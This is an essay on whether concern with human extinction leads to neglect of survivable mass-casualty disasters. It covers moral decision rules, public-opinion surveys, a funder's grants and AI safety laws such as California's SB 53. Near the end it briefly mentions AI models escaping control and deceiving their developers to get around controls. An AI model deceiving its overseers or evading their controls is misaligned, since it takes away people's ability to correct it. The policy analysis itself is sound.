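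Concern for future people can count against immediate relief even when extinction isn't at stake. Moller (2006) supposes that future deaths matter as much as present ones, that aid will still be able to save lives in poor countries, that the cost of saving a life will fall, and that donors can make their money grow in the meantime. If so, it is hard to deny that donors should wait. At 5% real growth, money that could save 200 people today could save about 530 in 20 years, even if the cost per life stayed the same. Moller explains this argument but does not claim to vindicate it. Someone facing famine today could fairly object that waiting would let her die in order to save other people later.

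Private donors can avoid some of the conflict. After a disaster, many people give to relief and almost nobody gives to shelters, so a longtermist could want society as a whole to spend far more on relief than on shelters and still give her own money to shelters. A government can't avoid the conflict this way, because it decides how the total is divided.

### Rules that count both reasons

Most readers will want to give both reasons some weight. There are several ways to do that, and the warning-shot pandemic is a good test of them. Suppose it kills 10 million people and lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

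#### One sum

The simplest rule is to add up all the lives at stake, present and future. If there are 10^16 future lives, the rule requires letting the pandemic happen. The rule's main weakness is that the direct death toll almost never affects the answer, which depends on whether the estimated change in extinction risk is positive or negative.

Defenders of the sum can say that nobody should use it directly. Beckstead's thesis gives the example of a financial trader who may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every transaction. "Always prevent mass deaths" could be such a rule, since people who let disasters happen for the sake of a distant benefit would probably make terrible mistakes. This is good advice for a utilitarian. But a trader who becomes confident that a rule is losing money will drop it, and someone who became confident in the benefits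 of a warning shot would have the same reason to drop the rule about mass deaths.

Another possibility is to cap the value of the future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia where a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live at any one time. They find it intuitive that we shouldn't give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future would be. A cap helps avoid such gambles, but it has to be low to change the answer here. If the future could never be worth more than a trillion good lives, the fall of 0.1 percentage points would still be worth a billion lives, a hundred times the direct toll.

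#### Weighting by credence

People are often unsure which moral theory is right. The Cold Takes post *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* describes someone who is convinced that extinction-level risks such as AI matter but conflicted about whether giving a person the chance to exist is as good as preventing a premature death.

One way to handle this uncertainty is to multiply each theory's result by one's confidence in it. Suppose someone is 90% confident that only people alive today count, and 10% confident in the sum with 10^16 lives. For people alive today, the pandemic kills 10 million and saves 8 million in expectation, a net loss of 2 million lives. By the other theory, it brings a net gain of about 10 trillion. The weighted total is

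0.9 × (−2 million) + 0.1 × (10 trillion) ≈ +1 trillion,

so she should let the pandemic happen. She should do so even if her confidence in the second theory were only 1 in 1 million, because the break-even point is about 1 in 5 million. The rule's main weakness is that the theory with the largest numbers takes over. It also assumes that a life in one theory is worth the same as a life in another, which is far from obvious.

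Giving each theory votes in proportion to her confidence would avoid this, because the theory she is 90% confident in would win and she would prevent the pandemic. But if she became 60% confident in the sum with 10^16 lives, that theory would win instead, and her 40% confidence that only living people matter would have no influence on this decision.

#### Separate budgets

A government could reserve one budget for people now alive and another for the long-term future. In the warning-shot case, the first budget would pay to prevent the pandemic, and the size of the future would not affect that decision. This divides money between the two concerns much as the vote divides influence between theories, except that both sides always get something. After a disaster, for example, relief and shelters would both get funding.

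Shulman and Thornley's proposed limit on catastrophe spending could define the first budget, because it gives a clear test of what protecting living citizens is worth. The government would also have to forbid each office from undoing the other's work, because officials in charge of the long-term budget would have a reason to obstruct efforts to prevent a disaster that served long-term goals.

The main weakness of separate budgets is that the two reasons don't determine how large each should be, so a government could split the money equally or nine to one. Wherever it draws the line, someone can point to a programme on one side that would do more good than the last one funded on the other. A legislature can settle the split by bargaining, as it does for schools and roads, but a split that people accept may still get the balance wrong.

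#### A constraint on mass deaths

One can also accept that an outcome would be better and still think it would be wrong to bring it about. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) allows for this by distinguishing claims about which outcomes are best from claims about what people ought to do. A constraint against mass deaths would be a claim about what people ought to do, and it would forbid causing the pandemic, letting it happen for its benefits, or welcoming it.

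The constraint is too broad if it bans allowing deaths. A government choosing between the chemical accident and the pathogen attack will allow some deaths whatever it does, and so will any government with a limited health budget. A narrower version forbids treating the good effects of mass deaths as a reason not to prevent them. Under this version, a government may still turn down a prevention programme because it costs too much or because another would save more people, but not because the disaster would be a useful warning. The government then can't count the pandemic's 0.1-point benefit as a reason to allow it, so it prevents the pandemic.

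This rule best fits what Elmore and Bostrom say about warning shots, and it allows planning for a disaster without wanting one. Critics can object that it is lopsided, because it counts a disaster's bad effects on extinction risk but ignores the good ones. That would be a fair criticism if the rule were a way of estimating risk, but it only limits which reasons people may act on, and their forecasts can still include the good effects.

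The constraint is hardest to defend when the benefit is very large. Suppose extinction were nearly certain within ten years and only the warning from a pandemic that killed 10 million people could prevent it. Those people would probably die anyway without the pandemic, and many of them might prefer the pandemic if they did not know who would die in it. Few people would hold to the constraint in that case. Once its defenders allow an exception, they have to say how large a reduction in extinction risk justifies one, and every number between 1 in 800 and near certainty looks equally arbitrary.

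## What surveys, funding and AI rules show

The charge of neglect is partly a claim about behaviour. If attention to extinction makes survivable disasters seem less important, we would expect people who read about extinction to worry less about other harms, funders to move money away from those harms, and lawmakers to write rules that ignore them. Researchers have tested parts of this claim with surveys, and grant totals and legal texts provide evidence about the rest.

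### Parfit's question, put to the public

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the two nuclear wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered its toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to everyone.

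The researchers asked one group about a catastrophe whose victims were zebras, and another about a catastrophe that left people sterile without killing them. They reminded a third group to consider the long-term consequences, and told a fourth that any survivors would recover and their descendants would live in a world without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share who thought the second step was worse, in a British sample of 1,251 people and an American sample of 855.

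| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Every version raised the share significantly above that of the plain version, except the sterility version in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them.

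That is probably right, but a person could also choose the first step for a longtermist reason. The plain question does not mention recovery, so someone who shared Beckstead's doubts about it might think that losing 80% of humanity would already ruin most of the future and that killing the rest would add less harm. The version with the very good future both removes this doubt and improves the future, so it is hard to tell how much each change affected the answers.

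The researchers also recruited people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and put the plain question to those who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) thought the second step was worse. Oxford students fell in between, at 37%. Cremer and Kemp worry that the field's values are unrepresentative, and on this question they plainly are, though 28 people is a very small group.

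These results don't measure neglect, since people who rank extinction as far worse may care as much as anyone else about the 80% who would die in the smaller catastrophe. The comparison also starts from more than six billion deaths, far above the toll of any disaster humanity has survived. The study shows that most people don't share the ranking behind maxipok, but many move towards it when given a description of the future.

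### Extinction against healthcare

People might find extinction terrible and still want governments to spend their money on other things. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on this question, conducted between 2022 and 2024, four in the United States and one in China.

Survey answers depended heavily on the question. In one study, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In another, 251 Americans ranked eight issues. On average, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue.

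They ranked it low even though they saw a real chance of extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But when the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The comparison made extinction look larger, and the median probability at which they would give it top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. In a second experiment, with 568 Americans, half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value and were told to use it in their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%. Neither exercise changed how people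 divided resources between extinction and five current concerns, such as healthcare and education.

So making extinction look worse took nothing away from healthcare. This is mild evidence against the charge of neglect, at least among the public. It is also discouraging for anyone hoping to win public support with the escalation argument, which relies on the kind of multiplication the second group had just practised.

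All the participants came from online panels, and the researchers asked about extinction in general, not AI in particular. People don't seem to have ranked the issues by number of deaths, since car crashes came last. The biggest gap, which Coleman and colleagues point out, is that they did not compare preventing extinction with preventing catastrophes that humanity would survive. Healthcare and homelessness are poor substitutes for such catastrophes, because people experience them every day and have never experienced an engineered pandemic.

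### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

The most direct test of distraction concerns AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

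In the first and third experiments, the stories about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Any distracting effect of a few headlines is probably small or absent.

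The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the paper for the stronger claim that worries about AI tend to go together. The first experiment gives this some support, since the stories about existential risk also slightly raised people's sense that AI could cause immediate harm. The effect was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction.

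The main limitation of Hoes and Gilardi's study for mass-casualty events is that its immediate harms were things like bias, misinformation and job losses, not an AI-enabled pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a legislature has to divide limited time among risks.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes a similar point. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against the simple claim that individuals lose interest in present harms, but treats the effects on institutions as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

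One common claim is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draws institutions' attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates three things a defender of this claim would have to show: that hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the hype then drew attention away. The second step is weak, because the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. This is a good reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't prove that institutions aren't distracted.

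There is a little evidence about which AI risks worry the people who advise institutions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts could each name the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. The top category covers most of the AI mass-casualty events that writers discuss, so concern about extinction has not displaced concern about these events among the experts. However, a five-year horizon favours such risks, and some experts who fear extinction may expect it later.

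Governments can neglect catastrophes without being distracted by talk of extinction. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people working on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several thought governments act only after a disaster of some size. In early 2020 a UN official responsible for health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The researchers found these people through contacts and did not ask them to choose between preventing extinction and preventing survivable disasters. But governments that wait for a disaster before acting will neglect both.

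### What one funder pays for

The Open Philanthropy Project, where Beckstead worked, is now called Coefficient Giving. It is a useful case because it funds work on both global catastrophic risks and global health. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014), who now runs the organization, explained how it would choose among the catastrophic risks. Berger defined these as risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to extinction.

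This covers far more than extinction, but the number of deaths does not decide what counts. Berger thought antibiotic resistance was a growing threat to public health but unlikely to threaten civilization, because humanity had survived without antibiotics until about 1940. He also expected others to work on it. He did not count accidents and crime involving AI as global catastrophic risks either.

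This is a very clear example of what the critics object to. Resistant infections can kill enormous numbers of people, and Berger passed over them partly because humanity would survive. But he was deciding only what belonged in the budget for catastrophic risks, and nothing he wrote stopped the organization from funding work on resistant infections as a health problem. His first choice was biosecurity, where he thought natural pandemics, especially influenza, were probably the greatest current threat.

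A year later, Beckstead gave the reasons more explicitly in an essay for GiveWell. He wrote that he and his colleagues might substantially change their approach if they stopped believing that survivable disasters carry about as much long-term risk as extinction events. So this budget covered survivable disasters largely because of their effect on the long-term future. He was writing for longtermists, but he was also describing how the organization worked.

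Spending since then looks less one-sided. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (both 2026).

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | On course for over $1 billion |
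| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | No comparable figure | Over $400 million | No comparable figure |

According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), Berger's organization gave more than $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50%. AI and biosecurity together received $416 million, about as much as global health and wellbeing. AI seems likely to pull well ahead in 2026.

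Health spending has grown too. Coefficient Giving's largest grant to date, $276 million shared with GiveWell, pays for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria is a leading cause of death among young children. Coefficient Giving also committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes that GiveWell recommends, and later said it was increasing that amount. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced further funding, apparently from the same funder.

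Funding grew in both areas, so the money for reducing extinction risk did not come straight out of the money for helping people alive today. The charge may still hold in a subtler form, because the organization might have spent the extra hundreds of millions on malaria if it had never taken an interest in AI, and no one can tell from the accounts what it would have done. Bed nets also don't prevent mass-casualty events. Biosecurity funding comes closest to doing that, and in 2025 it was less than a fifth of AI funding.

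The neglect might also be more a lack of experts than of money. Wikipedia's article *Coefficient Giving* quotes critics who say that by "flooding" biosecurity with grants, the organization draws experienced researchers towards a "narrow, extremely unlikely" kind of danger. This is plausible, because the supply of experienced biologists can't double in a year the way funding can. Showing it would take evidence of what those researchers would otherwise have worked on.

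#### What a budget reveals

A $276 million grant for bed nets is good evidence that the funder values the lives of people now alive for their own sake, because nobody buys bed nets to prevent extinction. An organization that strictly followed Bostrom's calculation would probably have spent the money on AI.

The biosecurity grants can be justified either by reducing extinction risk or by protecting the victims of smaller disasters. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that advances in AI and biotechnology may increase existential risk, for example by helping people who want to make novel biological weapons. The work it offered to fund, preventing engineered threats and improving the response to them, would also protect people in a pandemic that did not threaten humanity's survival.

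Other grants on AI have little to do with extinction. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a programme of $10–30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. This is far less than $1 billion, but the amount could reflect the small number of people working on the subject as much as the funder's priorities.

In effect, Coefficient Giving keeps separate budgets for people alive today and for the long-term future. This protects its funding for bed nets, which would rank below long-term work if the two were compared directly. The grants do not show why it divided its money this way.

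### What AI rules count as a catastrophe

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to set thresholds for how bad an event must be before special duties apply. All of these thresholds are tiny compared with extinction.

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first US law on advanced AI. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

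New York's legislature first set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The amendments that finalized the act in 2026 replaced this with a definition modelled on California's.

The companies' own thresholds have been higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The April 2025 version concerns "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave almost the same figures as examples in its first version, from 2023.

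The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk by a model's effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without giving a number of deaths. Companies that follow a voluntary 2025 code of practice, which helps them comply with the Act, must assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. One death can be enough to require a company to report a serious incident.

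Neither California's SB 53 nor the European code uses extinction to justify its threshold. SB 53's opening findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, comes closest. It counted existential risk among the catastrophic risks it covered but set its threshold far lower.

California's numbers, 50 casualties and $1 billion, work out to $20 million per person. A cost-benefit analyst would find that fairly natural, since it is less than twice the $11.8 million the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. OpenAI's figures imply a value closer to $100 million per person. Neither text derives its numbers this way, and they were probably chosen because they are round rather than derived from a theory of value.

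On paper, then, lawmakers have addressed survivable disasters and, if anything, left out the far future. Thresholds can still be a poor guide to enforcement, and a company might satisfy SB 53 by publishing a document that covers one danger at length and the others briefly. A terrible accident can also fall below the threshold. In California, a fault that killed 30 hospital patients would not count as a catastrophe, though other laws would apply.

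These definitions are weak evidence of why their supporters wanted them. Someone who fears extinction may back a 50-person threshold because small disasters reveal problems early, or because a law about human extinction would never pass, while someone who has never thought about extinction may simply think 50 deaths are too many. SB 53 also covers some incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but both supporters would want to know about those too.

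### Testing for the reason

To tell whether someone is moved by the direct toll or the long-term threat, a researcher would need a choice where the two reasons favor different options. Most real choices aren't like that, so the biosecurity grants and the wording of SB 53 are consistent with either reason. Berger's remark about antibiotic resistance is useful because it concerns a rare case where the direct toll was large and the long-term threat seemed small. But it is a single remark from 2014, and he gave another reason for the decision.

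Researchers could run Parfit's test as a survey by asking people who work on existential risk how much they would spend to prevent each of two pandemics. Both would kill 10 million people, but only one would also raise the risk of extinction. Respondents who would spend a great deal to prevent the other pandemic pass the test, because they still see the deaths as a reason to act. If they would spend almost nothing on it, the critics are right about them. The comparison that Coleman and colleagues call for, between extinction and survivable catastrophes, would help assess the charge of neglect but would not separate the wish to prevent deaths from the wish to reduce extinction risk.

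Even a good survey result would be limited evidence, because people know which answer sounds humane and give up nothing by choosing it. A person who sincerely valued the 10 million lives might still spend a fixed budget on the other pandemic, and a survey of her preferences can't show how much weight those deaths should have had.
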